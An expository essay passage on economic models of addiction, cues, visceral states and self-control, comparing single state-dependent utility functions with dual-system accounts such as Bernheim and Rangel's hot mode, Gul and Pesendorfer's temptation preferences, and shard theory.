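Their claim that tastes hardly differ between people is less plausible. An experiment that borrowed their framework and title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), measured people's attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence, and found considerable differences. But the case for a single utility function requires only that each person's own tastes stay the same.

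Stigler and Becker accepted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. This standard is reasonable but lenient, because an economist who can always add another circumstance to the function will rarely find a choice that refutes the thesis.

### Past drug use as a state

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the heroin example into a full model. A person's utility at any moment is u(y,c,S), where c is her consumption of the addictive good, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that represents her past use. Leaving out anything she spends on reducing the stock, it changes according to a simple rule:

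change in S = c − δS

Here δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. If a smoker smokes a pack a day and a fifth of the stock fades daily, the stock levels off at five packs. After a week without smoking, about a fifth of that stock is left.

The stock has two effects, which these invented utilities illustrate:

| | No cigarettes today | A pack today | Gain from smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
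| **Little past use** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Heavy past use** | −10 | −1 | 9 |

The heavy smoker enjoys her pack less than the light smoker does (−1 versus 2), an effect called tolerance. But smoking the pack instead of going without raises her utility much more than it raises the light smoker's, so past use leads to more use.

In this model, the smoker weighs the gain from each pack against its future harm, and both grow as the stock grows. Becker and Murphy show that past use increases present use only if the gain grows faster than the harm. People who care little about the future give the harm less weight, so they are more prone to harmful addictions. "Rational" here means only that a person plans ahead consistently with stable tastes, even if she gives the future very little weight.

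When the effect of past use is strong enough, a person's use dwindles to nothing if her stock of past use is below a threshold, and keeps growing, at least for a time, if it is above. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people consistently smoke a little and why strong addictions tend to end abruptly. The threshold also means that a temporary state can have permanent effects. Someone who smokes heavily during a divorce may build up enough of a stock to keep her smoking long after the distress has passed.

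*Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* tested the model on data from an American health survey. The estimates suggested that smoking is addictive and that smokers take the future into account. But people can consider the future without foreseeing it accurately. The light smokers in the survey of American high school students greatly underestimated how likely they were to keep smoking, which a model with accurate foresight does not predict.

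### Paying to avoid a cue

The stock of past use changes over days or weeks, so it cannot explain why a comfortable smoker badly wants a cigarette five minutes later, when a friend lights up. In *A Cue-Theory of Consumption*, Laibson (2001) added a state that can change within minutes. After a person has repeatedly consumed something when a cue was present, the cue itself increases how much she gains from consuming more of it.

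The theory's biological basis is a learned reaction like the one that made animals warm up before an expected injection of alcohol. If the drug doesn't come, the reaction leaves a person worse off than if there had been no cue. If she does take the drug, it improves her comfort more than it would have without the cue.

A small invented example shows how this works. A smoker is 2 units short of feeling comfortable, and a cigarette makes up those 2 units. Seeing her friends smoke triggers a reaction, k, that leaves her 1 unit further short. Her discomfort is the square of the shortfall, and a cigarette costs her 7 units in money and future health. If c is 1 when she smokes and 0 when she doesn't, her utility is:

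u(c,k) = −(2 + k − 2c)² − 7c

| | Doesn't smoke | Smokes |
|---|---|---|
| **No cue (k = 0)** | −4 | −7 |
| **Cue (k = 1)** | −9 | −8 |

Without the cue, a cigarette relieves 4 units of discomfort, less than its cost of 7. With the cue, it relieves 8 units, so she smokes.

She is right to smoke once the cue has appeared, but her utility is then −8, and it would have been −4 without the cue. If she foresees this, she will give up as much as 4 units to avoid the cue, for instance by missing a party worth 3 units to her. So a person with fixed tastes and perfect foresight has a reason to avoid temptation.

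The cue also makes her look impatient. At the party she accepts a cost that falls mostly in the future in return for relief now, though she would have refused an hour earlier. She does this even though the equation does not discount future costs. Laibson likewise derives bursts of impatience from cues.

A cue theory answers Loewenstein's complaint about explaining impulsive behaviour by impatience alone. Cookie shops vent the smell of baking into shopping malls. If people just give extra weight to whatever they can have immediately, the smell should make no difference, because the cookies are just as available without it. In a cue theory, the smell raises the cookies' value.

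Commitment is harder to justify. If the smoker goes to the party and leaves her cigarettes at home, she ends up at −9 instead of −8, so in this example she should avoid her friends rather than her cigarettes. Leaving the packet behind makes sense only if the packet itself is the cue, because its absence then takes her from −8 back to −4. If people accurately weigh the relief against the harm, they have no reason to remove an option unless its presence changes their state.

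The evidence that cues raise value is mixed. Smelling a snack and imagining its taste raised people's bids for it, but the beer-themed room did not make drinkers value a sip more.

### Loewenstein's own equations

Loewenstein's 1996 paper is best known for its examples of people losing control, but its mathematics belongs to the same family. He writes the total utility of a plan as:

U = Σₜ u(xₜ, aₜ, t)

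For each time t, x lists what the person consumes and a lists the levels of her visceral factors, such as hunger and pain. The sum is her total utility over time. The utility function is u(c,s) with different letters and an explicit t, which allows for delay.

In this general version, any visceral factor can change the value of anything. Loewenstein also gives a narrower one, in which each good has its own value function, v, and at most one visceral factor affects it:

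U = Σₜ u(v₁(xₜ₁, aₜ₁, t), …, vₙ(xₜₙ, aₜₙ, t))

Hunger, for example, affects the value of a meal but not the value of an evening's dancing. The outer function u combines these values and determines whether the person would rather go out to eat or to dance. Loewenstein describes u as capturing stable preferences across different kinds of consumption, which Stigler and Becker could have accepted.

The narrower version fits the evidence on hunger fairly well. But withdrawal and pain also changed people's choices about money, so explaining those results requires the general version.

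Both versions also account for how unpleasant the state is. Loewenstein assumes that hunger makes a solid meal more valuable and having no meal worse. In the smoker's table, the cue likewise makes a cigarette more valuable and going without one more uncomfortable.

### Four reasons to keep states and tastes apart

Loewenstein wrote down these equations but resisted treating visceral factors as inputs into tastes. He gave four reasons, and someone who believes in a single utility function can accept most of them.

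Visceral factors affect well-being directly. Whether I would be better off with different tastes is an abstract philosophical question, but I would obviously be better off without a toothache. This is consistent with a single utility function, because the toothache is an input rather than a taste, and inputs can be good or bad in themselves. In the cue example, the state lowers the smoker's utility whatever she does. Loewenstein remarks that visceral factors resemble consumption in this respect, and consumption is already an input to every utility function.

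These states also change predictably with outside circumstances. People get hungry when they haven't eaten, and a meal ends the hunger without permanently changing how they behave. An input to a fixed function ought to behave this way, which supports the defender of a single utility function. Tastes, by contrast, change slowly through experience and reflection.

Visceral factors usually change faster than tastes, but one utility function can still take both as inputs. An electricity bill, for example, depends on this month's use and on a tariff that may not change for years. Addiction also blurs the distinction between fast and slow factors, because craving can come and go within minutes while the stock of past use that strengthens it builds up over years.

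Loewenstein's remaining reason for distinguishing tastes from visceral factors is that they depend on different brain mechanisms. He argues that tastes are information stored in memory about how desirable things are, whereas visceral factors reflect the chemical regulation of the body. As evidence that visceral factors share a chemical basis, he notes that the drug fluoxetine seemed to help with overeating, compulsive shopping, phobias and addiction.

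The defender can reply that a utility function describes how value depends on its inputs, not which part of the brain supplies them. In mice, hunger and thirst signals start in different cells but adjust the responses of many of the same dopamine neurons. Loewenstein also accepts that tastes and visceral factors shape each other. A taste for barbecued chicken may make someone hungry when they smell charcoal and grease, and eating the chicken then strengthens the taste.

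But this reply assumes that the state works by changing how much the person values things. The objection still holds if the state can produce behaviour without changing those values. Loewenstein describes a woman who had gained more than a hundred pounds since brain surgery. At lunchtime she told her examiners that she wasn't hungry and didn't want a steak. A few minutes later she saw other patients eating, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. When the examiners immediately asked her again, she gave the same answers. A utility function based on her behaviour would give food a very high value, while one based on her answers would give it a low value.

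A single patient with a brain injury is weak evidence about other people, but Loewenstein thinks that a milder version of the same split is common. His first proposition distinguishes the value that a person's behaviour implies from the value that she regards as being in her interest. The two agree when a visceral factor is weak and diverge as it gets stronger. For example, a slightly sleepy person might act as though an extra hour in bed were worth 2 units, and believe that it is. When she is exhausted, she might act as though it were worth 9 but believe that it is worth only 4. A single utility function can assign the hour only one of these values in that state.

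The defender could say that 9 is the true value and that the person's disapproval is just talk, or a standard she adopted when she was wide awake. This is sometimes right, since a patient in withdrawal who gives up $75 for a dose may be paying a fair price for relief. The defense is less convincing for Loewenstein's example of a former heroin user who rushed out to find the drug even while knowing that it was a disastrous thing to do.

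Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, therefore assume instead that mechanisms such as attention affect behaviour independently of preferences. Once a model allows more than one valuation, it becomes unclear which one measures a person's welfare. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior*, which models a person as having a cold self and a hot one, gives two possible measures, the cold self's utility and the total utility of both selves. An advertisement that pushes someone towards the hot state always lowers the cold self's utility, but does not necessarily lower the total.

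### One function and a bad forecast

A forecast with projection bias mixes u(c,s) and u(c,s′), which are the same function evaluated at two different states, so the model adds only the parameter alpha, not a second valuation of this kind. The idea is old: according to Shefrin's *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (2025), the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in 1889 that people compare present and future satisfactions on a single scale and systematically underestimate their future wants.

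The smoker's party shows what changes. Suppose that her friends' company is worth 3.5 units to her. With accurate foresight she stays at home, because the cue would cost her 4. Now give her an alpha of 0.4 and let her decide at home, where there is no cue:

- **Forecast if she goes and doesn't smoke:** 0.6 × (−9) + 0.4 × (−4) = −7.0
- **Forecast if she goes and smokes:** 0.6 × (−8) + 0.4 × (−7) = −7.6

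She expects to resist and the cue to lower her utility by only 3 units, from −4 to −7. Company would add 3.5, so she goes. When her friends light up, she smokes, and ends the evening at −8 + 3.5 = −4.5, which is worse than the −4 she would have had at home. She differs from the smoker who stayed in only in what she expects, since they have the same tastes and both would smoke at the party.

Stigler and Becker point out that, in the rational theory, someone who takes heroin after accurately anticipating the consequences is better off than if somebody had stopped her. This no longer follows if the bias makes her underestimate how strongly she will crave the drug later. A ban, or a tax that discourages her from starting, could then leave her better off, judged by her own unchanged tastes.

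However, projection bias cannot explain the man who knew he was making a disastrous mistake as he looked for heroin. When a person chooses something to consume immediately, the state she is forecasting is her present state, so the two terms in the formula are equal and the forecast is correct whatever alpha is. The man might still have underestimated his later cravings, but that error would have made the heroin look less disastrous to him.

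## Separate systems that a state switches on

The man who rushed out to find heroin knew he was making a disastrous mistake, so a better forecast would not have helped him. Loewenstein argues that a strong craving can make people act against their own judgment without changing it. If so, behaviour comes from at least two processes, and states such as craving or fear affect how much influence each has.

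### What people do and what they think best

Loewenstein calls the value implied by a person's behaviour the "actual value", and the value the person considers to be in their interest the "desired value". His first proposition is that the gap between them widens as a visceral factor gets stronger. Both values can rise, since a hungry person reasonably thinks a sandwich is worth more than usual.

Relapse can involve this gap, the empathy gap, or both. Some former drinkers believe they can have one drink and stop, because they underestimate the craving it will cause. Their mistake, unlike the heroin user's, is a bad forecast.

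People with phobias typically know that the thing they fear is harmless, but their fear prevents them from acting on that knowledge. Pleasure can't explain why someone avoids a lift, as it might explain heroin use, but relief can. Someone who climbs ten flights of stairs instead spares herself terror, and a single utility function can count that as a benefit. Her phobia is evidence of two valuations only if she thinks, while standing in front of the lift, that the relief isn't worth the climb.

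Loewenstein's most convincing example is the novelist William Styron, who wrote a memoir of his depression. Styron felt an almost overwhelming desire to kill himself, recognised that doing so was against his interest, and sought psychiatric help. He acted on this judgment while he was still depressed, so he was not just saying it or repeating a view he had held only before he became ill.

Usually, though, researchers can learn what people think best only by asking them. Loewenstein himself distrusts such reports. He suggests that a man whose tic throws his hand towards his head will eventually develop an itch that seems to need scratching. If people invent reasons for what they do, they may also invent disapproval of it. Loewenstein thought his third proposition, about impatience, was especially easy to test because it doesn't mention desired value.

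### A cue that triggers a hot mode

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel turned the idea of acting against one's own judgment into a full model of addiction. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, start from three premises: addicts often use drugs by mistake, experience makes them more sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and they understand this about themselves and try to manage it. An earlier version of the paper sets out each period of the person's life as follows:

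1. The person starts in a cold mode. She considers all her options and correctly foresees their consequences, including the risk of losing control later.
2. She chooses her surroundings. She can go to a party where the drug is available, stay at home, or enter a clinic where she can't get the drug.
3. She may come across a cue that triggers a hot mode. This is more likely at the party than at home, and it generally becomes more likely the more she has used the drug before. It cannot happen to someone who has never used it.
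4. If she is still in the cold mode, she follows her plan. In the hot mode, she uses the drug if she can get it, whatever she had planned.
5. Using the drug moves her one step up a ladder of addiction, and abstaining moves her one step down. The next period starts in the cold mode.

In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a drug user's preferences are the same in both decision-making modes. The cue narrows her attention to the drug and the high, so she overlooks options and consequences she would otherwise care about. Bernheim and Rangel contrast this with Loewenstein's approach, in which a person in a hot state applies a false utility function.

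One round of the model shows how she chooses her surroundings. Suppose the party is worth 10 units to her, an evening at home 8, and the clinic 6 after its cost. Using the drug adds 2 units today but moves her up the ladder instead of down, which lowers her future payoff by 8, so each use leaves her 6 units worse off. The chance that a cue triggers the hot mode is 50% at the party and 10% at home.

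- **Go to the party and use:** 10 + 2 − 8 = 4
- **Go to the party and try to abstain:** 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7
- **Stay at home and try to abstain:** 8 − 0.1 × 6 = 7.4
- **Enter the clinic:** 6

She stays at home. Nine times out of ten, nothing triggers the hot mode that evening, and she ends up with 8 units. The other time, something like a television advertisement triggers it, and she ends up with 2.

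Her best choice depends on the future cost of using the drug:

| Future cost of using today | Party, using | Party, trying to abstain | Home, trying to abstain | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **11** | 10.5 | 8.1 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | **9** | 7.8 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 | **7.4** | 6 |
| 30 | −18 | −4 | 5.2 | **6** |

The full model derives this cost from how much worse life is higher up the ladder, which in turn depends on what she will do when she gets there. Cheaper treatment for the most severely addicted can therefore increase drug use among people at an earlier stage, because it makes severe addiction less bad for them. Bernheim and Rangel see this as an argument for early intervention.

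### Why she would want the drug out of reach

When a cue triggers the hot mode at the party, she ends up with 4 units if the drug is there and 10 if it isn't, so she would pay to have someone remove it beforehand. In Laibson's cue theory, by contrast, a smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home is worse off at the party, because by then smoking is the right choice for her.

Some addicts check into clinics because they expect cravings and want to be unable to act on them. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if people always chose correctly given their cravings, a patient would prefer a clinic that supplied the drug on request, because she could always decline it and would have it when she needed it.

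However, the hot mode is too extreme a description of craving. Some drinkers take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink, and Bernheim and Rangel cite this as behaviour that a theory of addiction should explain. But disulfiram deters only people who can still think about being ill, and a person in the model's hot mode drinks regardless. Experiments also found that people respond to money while craving. Smokers holding a lit cigarette accepted money to wait, and patients in withdrawal turned down an extra dose if offered enough money instead.

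The assumption also matters for policy. If a person in the hot mode buys at any price, a tax doesn't stop her and only makes her mistake more expensive. Bernheim and Rangel find that subsidising a drug is sometimes best even though people already use too much of it, and that in the same circumstances a ban may be better than a tax. These conclusions are less secure if people who have a craving still respond to prices.

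### Evidence that attention matters

Bernheim and Rangel cite several kinds of evidence that people can fail to act on preferences they still have. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7% stopped for more than three months. These figures fit a model in which people plan in one mode and smoke in another, but they also fit ordinary impatience, so they are not strong evidence for either explanation.

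The evidence on attention is more specific. Addicts who are craving a drug are less likely to use it, at least for a while, if someone reminds them of consequences they already know. Many former drinkers keep going to Alcoholics Anonymous meetings for years, although they learn nothing new there. The children in Walter Mischel's experiments found it harder to wait with a treat in front of them, and the older ones seemed to know this. When researchers asked whether they wanted the treat covered, those under four didn't care, while those over five wanted it hidden and could partly explain why.

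According to Loewenstein, Gold (1994) asked some gay men to recall an occasion when they had had unprotected sex, identify what they had told themselves at the time, and say how reasonable it now seemed. Afterwards, 17% of them had unprotected sex at least twice, compared with 41% of men who saw educational posters and 42% of a control group. The men may have underreported what they did, but the result suggests that examining hot-state reasoning while in a cold state can help more than information does.

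None of this requires a second system. A defender of a single utility function can describe the sight of a treat as a cue that makes the treat more valuable, and hiding it as a way to avoid the cue. Reminders are harder to explain, because they change behaviour without changing what the person knows or what is on offer. But a reminder might work by making the person anxious, and anxiety is another state that preferences can depend on.

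Fear provides the clearest biological evidence. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux found that signals from the senses reach the amygdala by a short direct route and by a slower one through the cortex. A hiker can therefore jump back from a stick that looks like a snake before working out what it is. But finding a drug dealer, unlike jumping back, takes time and planning, so a fast route through the brain can't be the whole explanation for a relapse.

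### When is someone in the hot mode?

A model with two modes can explain any choice if the researcher decides afterwards which mode the person was in. If she took a drug, the researcher can say she was in the hot mode, and if she refused it, that she was in the cold one. The model can rule out a choice only if the researcher fixes the rule for switching between modes in advance.

Bernheim and Rangel partly provide one, since the chance of entering the hot mode depends on past use and on surroundings. Their model predicts that people who move away from the places where they took drugs should relapse less. Bernheim and Rangel cite research that found that American soldiers addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often after returning home than other young male addicts did. But the soldiers had also left a war and may have found heroin harder to get at home,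 so a person with one utility function could have behaved the same way.

The rule also allows for a forecasting error. Bernheim and Rangel assume that people know the odds of losing control, so their model has a state effect but no empathy gap. Suppose the woman in the example thinks she has a 20% chance of entering the hot mode at the party. She then expects 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8 units from going, which is better than staying at home, but the true average is 7. Her cold-to-hot gap is an error about how likely she is to lose control, not how much she will enjoy the drug. Smokers who believed they had high self-control made a similar mistake when they kept their cigarettes too close.

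### Two systems and the cost of willpower

Craving varies in strength, so a switch with two positions is a crude way to represent it. Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, instead treat behaviour as the result of an interaction between a deliberative process and an affective, or emotional, one. Deliberation can overrule emotion, but doing so takes willpower, which has a cost. In simplified notation, the person chooses the option x with the highest value of:

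U(x) − h × [M(x*) − M(x)]

U(x) is how good the option seems on reflection, and M(x) is how strongly it attracts her emotionally. x* is the option that attracts her most, so the part in brackets is the attraction she has to resist to choose x. h is the effort needed to resist each unit of attraction, and it rises when she is tired, stressed or distracted.

For example, suppose that on reflection a woman values fruit at 5 and cake at 0. When she is full, cake attracts her by 2 and fruit by 1. When she is hungry, the figures are 8 and 2. Cake is always x* here, so its value is always 0, and she chooses fruit whenever its value is above that:

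| | Rested (h = 0.5) | Tired (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Full** | 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 | 5 − 1 × 1 = 4 |
| **Hungry** | 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 | 5 − 1 × 6 = −1 |

She eats the cake only when she is both hungry and tired. Her reflective judgment is the same in all four combinations of hunger and tiredness, but the two together prevent her from acting on it. Loewenstein's first proposition follows, because a stronger visceral factor makes that judgment harder for her to act on.

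A person can also change the emotional attraction of an option instead of using willpower to resist. Loewenstein describes driving home through the night after canoeing trips with a friend. He kept himself awake by imagining ringing the doorbell of his friend's parents to tell them their son had died in a car crash. In the formula, this raises M for staying awake, so staying awake takes less willpower.

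An observer can't detect the two systems from her choices between fruit and cake alone. M(x*) is the same whichever option she chooses, so she will always pick the option with the highest U(x) + h × M(x). That is a single utility function with hunger and tiredness as inputs, so u(c,s) can describe all of these choices.

Taking the cake off the menu helps her, because fruit is then the option that attracts her most and choosing it takes no willpower. When she is hungry but rested, fruit is worth 5 to her on its own and only 2 with cake beside it. She would therefore give up as much as 3 units to have the cake taken away, even though she would not have eaten it. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, someone who is sure to resist has no reason to give up anything to remove the temptation.

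This formula, too, can be used to explain a choice after the fact. If she eats the cake, one can say that the attraction was strong or that her willpower was weak. To predict her choice, researchers would have to measure both beforehand, and willpower has been difficult to measure.

### Planners, doers and successive interests

Economists had described a divided self well before these models. In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed that a person consists of a far-sighted planner and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. Like an employer with selfish staff, the planner can change the doers' incentives or impose rules that limit their choices. Adamo and Malizia (2021), in *Uncertainty and Demand for Insurance*, stress that in this model both sets of tastes exist at the same moment, whereas earlier accounts had a person's tastes change over time. They connect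 the doer with hot states, but in the original model a planner and a doer can disagree without one, for example about saving for a pension.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that a person's interests take turns, depending on which reward is close, with no permanent planner among them. He relies on the discounting formula that the Dundee researchers used for hunger, V = R / (1 + kD). Suppose that a woman's k is 1 per day, a drink on Friday night is worth 6 to her, and a clear head on Saturday is worth 10. On Wednesday, the drink is worth 6/3 = 2 and the clear head 10/4 = 2.5, so she plans not to drink. On Friday night, the drink is worth 6 and the clear head only 5.

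She can still resist if she links tonight's choice to her later ones. If she thinks that drinking tonight means she will also drink on each of the next nine nights, she compares ten drinks with ten clear heads. Valued from tonight, the drinks are worth 17.6 and the clear heads 20.2, so she abstains. This explains why people make strict rules for themselves and why one lapse can do so much damage. Once she has broken the rule, she no longer expects that abstaining tonight guarantees she will abstain tomorrow.

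Loewenstein thinks short-sighted and far-sighted selves are only metaphors. If a short-sighted self existed, he argues, it should sometimes help later short-sighted selves. Yet people who sleep in rarely disable the alarm clock so that they can sleep in again tomorrow. Far-sighted selves do cooperate with each other. For example, someone may decide to put the clock across the room every night. In his view, the far-sighted self is the person's fairly stable judgment of her own interest, and the short-sighted selves are just the effects of visceral factors.

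This is a good argument against little people inside the head, but not against separate processes, because a process can push someone towards food or sleep without having plans of its own.

### Shard theory: many influences built by reward

Shard theory involves many such processes instead of two. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 while working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described it as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

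*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, describes human values as influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person has a friendship shard, which favours similar plans in similar situations.

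When several shards are active, each pushes the person towards plans that would have led to its kind of reward in the past. A child with a juice shard will lean towards plans that involve juice, most strongly when juice is in sight. Hunger could be part of the context that activates a shard, so shard theory can accommodate state effects, although visceral factors are not its main subject.

Pope and Turner base their case partly on neuroscience, assuming that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch and that the genome supplies only fairly crude reward signals. They also argue that shards explain familiar oddities of behaviour, such as avoiding the sweets aisle in a supermarket so as not to feel tempted. They think this would make no sense for someone who simply maximised a utility function, because she could walk down the aisle and decide not to buy anything. But it makes sense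 for someone with a shard for sweets to avoid the sight that would activate it.

But shards aren't needed to explain this example. Laibson's smoker also avoids tempting parties, and she has a single utility function. Avoiding the sweets aisle is evidence only against a utility function that leaves out the person's state.

Research on the lamprey, a fish with a very simple brain, offers better support for bidding. In *The Hungry Brain* (2017), Stephan Guyenet describes how different brain regions each promote one action, such as fleeing or tracking prey. The strength of each region's signal depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state, and another part of the brain lets only the strongest through. These are separate processes that a state can strengthen, but choosing the strongest signal requires comparing them all on one scale, which is what a utility function provides.

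### What critics of shard theory say

One criticism is that the theory understates the role of genes. Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined twin studies covering more than 14 million pairs and found that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in human traits on average. Political and religious values are also partly heritable. These findings would be surprising if everyone's genes supplied the same few rewards and experience shaped the rest. Defenders reply that mathematical ability is heritable too, though presumably nobody is born knowing algebra. Genes may affect how people learn, or how rewarding they find certain things, without specifying any value directly. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to distinguish from its rivals.

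Others think the theory neglects deliberate thought. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares it with psychological research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning. But the theory doesn't deal with top-down influences, such as a person's existing beliefs and goals, which can shape what they learn from an experience. People can also reason their way to a policy and follow it in new situations. A shard for each situation could not explain this, but a more general shard for keeping to one's principles might.

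It is easy to explain any action by saying that a shard caused it, just as it is with the hot mode. Defenders answer that shards have to come from past rewards, so a person's history limits which ones she can have. Udell (2022), a supporter of the theory, accepts in *Shard Theory: An Overview* that it seems to get some facts about people wrong and that this might be enough to refute it, so the theory at least makes claims that could be false. In practice, though, nobody has a complete record of what has rewarded a person since birth, so one can easily imagine a suitable history for almost any behaviour.

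Researchers know much more about the histories of laboratory animals. The rats in Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment approached a lever once they lacked sodium, even though it had only ever been paired with something disgusting, so no past reward could have built a shard in favour of it. Defenders of shard theory could say that innate circuits respond directly when a sodium-starved rat expects salt. In that case, the state changed the rats' behaviour through an evolved process rather than one that reward had built.

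## What would tell the two accounts apart

Either two systems or a single utility function could explain why the woman ate the cake only when she was hungry and tired. Either could also explain any other set of choices that is consistent within each state, so a test of the two accounts needs evidence beyond what people choose in each state.

### Reversals fit both accounts

Suppose researchers know everything a person would choose from a finite list of options, both when she is hungry and when she is full.

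1. Her choices are consistent within each state. When she is hungry, she can compare any two options, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The same is true when she is full.
2. Rank the options as she ranks them when hungry and number them from worst to best. Those numbers are u(c, hungry). Her ranking when full gives u(c, full) in the same way.
3. Together, the two lists are a utility function u(c,s) that fits all her choices, however many of her preferences reverse.
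4. Now imagine two drives. One values each option at u(c, hungry) and has a weight of 1 when she is hungry and 0 when she is full. The other values each option at u(c, full) and has the opposite weights. The weighted sum of the drives equals u(c,s) in both states, so it fits all her choices too.
5. In the other direction, any weighted sum of drives gives each option a single number in each state, so it is already a u(c,s).

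The two descriptions differ very little in the burger example. Suppose her food drive is the number of burgers, with a weight of 5 when she is hungry and 1 when she is full, and her money drive is the number of dollars. Adding the weighted food drive to the money drive gives exactly the utility function from the opening section.

One might object that a drive with influence in only one state is a mathematical trick. A more serious theory would have only a few drives, which would let it make predictions. Suppose hunger changes only the weight of one food drive, and raises the value of one snack from $1 to $5 and another from $2 to $3. Then the second snack must be worth $2.50 at the level of hunger where the first is worth $3. But a single evaluator that gives food more weight as hunger increases predicts the same prices, so the test would show how many things hunger changes, not how many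 evaluators there are.

### So do bad forecasts

Misprediction might seem more promising, because a person who misjudges her own future choices looks divided. But one evaluator can forecast itself badly.

Suppose a sandwich is worth $1 to a woman when she is full and $6 when she is hungry, and her alpha is 0.4. After lunch, she has a sandwich she plans to eat that evening, when she will be hungry. She expects it to be worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = $4. Someone offers her $4.50, so she sells it. By evening a sandwich is worth $6 to her, so she buys it back for $5.50 and ends up with the same sandwich and $1 less.

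If her alpha were 0, she would have correctly expected the sandwich to be worth $6, refused the $4.50 and lost nothing. Her tastes would still reverse just as much, so the reversal alone does not cost her money. The most a trader could make from her in one round is just under $2, by buying the sandwich for slightly more than $4 and selling it back for slightly less than $6.

None of this depends on the number of drives. If her $6 came from a strong food drive and a weak wish to save money, she would lose the same dollar by underestimating how strong the food drive would become. If she predicted its strength correctly, she would keep the sandwich. The addict in Bernheim and Rangel's model has a hot mode that overrides her plans, but she forecasts it perfectly.

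People can also forecast correctly and still abandon a plan. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show this with the Amsterdam snack study, where about half the people planned on fruit and only about a fifth took it. They imagine people who share one state-dependent utility function and forecast correctly. On the day, each person has an 80% chance of feeling normal, when the unhealthy snack is better by 1 unit, and a 20% chance of feeling gorged, when the healthy snack is better by 5. People who don't yet know how they will feel plan on the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know this in advance and the rest do, about half will plan on the healthy snack and 20% will eat it.

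This population is far-fetched, since few people know a week ahead whether they will feel gorged. But Strack and Taubinsky prove a much more general result, which covers choices between two options and choices along a single scale where each person likes options less the further they are from a favourite. In these cases, broken plans can rule out a correct forecaster with one utility function only if an option she ranked higher in advance loses to the same alternative every time on the day. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study that has found this, and in Amsterdam one hungry person in ten still took fruit.

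This argument does not undermine the comparison down the columns of the snack table, because the people compared are choosing for the same future. Unless hunger today helps predict how someone will feel next week, a person who forecasts correctly should choose the same snack whether she is hungry or full now.

Strack and Taubinsky also suggest that asking people for prices is a better way to test broken plans. Suppose someone says in advance that she would pay $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead 80% of the time, and $5 to get the healthy one 20% of the time. On average, the healthy snack is then worth only 20 cents more to her, so her advance price was too high. This test works if money is worth the same to her in every state, which is plausible for hunger but doubtful for withdrawal or pain. Even a clear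 mismatch between the prices would show only that she had forecast badly or that she gives extra weight to the present, and neither explanation requires separate drives.

### Paying to lose an option

Willingness to pay for commitment looks like a better test. An addict with a hot mode has a reason to put the drug out of reach, but Laibson's smoker generally gains nothing by leaving her cigarettes at home.

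Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, weakened it by changing what preferences are about. Their example is a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger by lunchtime. In the morning she chooses a restaurant, which means choosing a menu, and they give her a single, stable preference over menus. The value of a menu A is:

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

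Here x and y can be any dish on the menu. The function u ranks the dishes as she would if she could commit to one, and v measures how tempting each dish is. She picks the dish with the highest u + v, and the most tempting dish on the menu lowers her utility whether or not she eats it.

For example, let the vegetarian dish have a u of 6 and a v of 1. Let the burger have a u of 2 and a v of 4 when the craving is mild or 6 when it is strong:

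| Menu | Value with a mild craving | Value with a strong craving |
|---|---|---|
| **Vegetarian dish only** | 6 | 6 |
| **Both dishes** | 3 (she eats the vegetarian dish) | 2 (she eats the burger) |
| **Burger only** | 2 | 2 |

With a mild craving, she would give up as much as 3 units to eat at a vegetarian restaurant, even though she would order the vegetarian dish anywhere. Her preference over menus never changes, so her wish to commit does not depend on a conflict between her present self and a future self with different preferences. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), Gul and Pesendorfer add that, with a finite number of choices, their model can reproduce all the behaviour that models of changing preferences produce.

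This may not count as a single evaluator, because the formula has the same form as Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein's two-system model of willpower. Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, derive Gul and Pesendorfer's menu preferences from a struggle between a planner and a doer. The doer cares only about v, while the planner cares about u + v. Each puts effort into getting its way, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

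With a mild craving, the burger is 3 units better than the vegetarian dish by the doer's standard, while the vegetarian dish is 1 unit better by the planner's. The doer therefore puts in three times as much effort, and the woman eats the burger three times out of four. Judged by u, the menu with both dishes is worth 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 to her, as in the table. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) similarly found that the basic version of its model with two selves is consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms.

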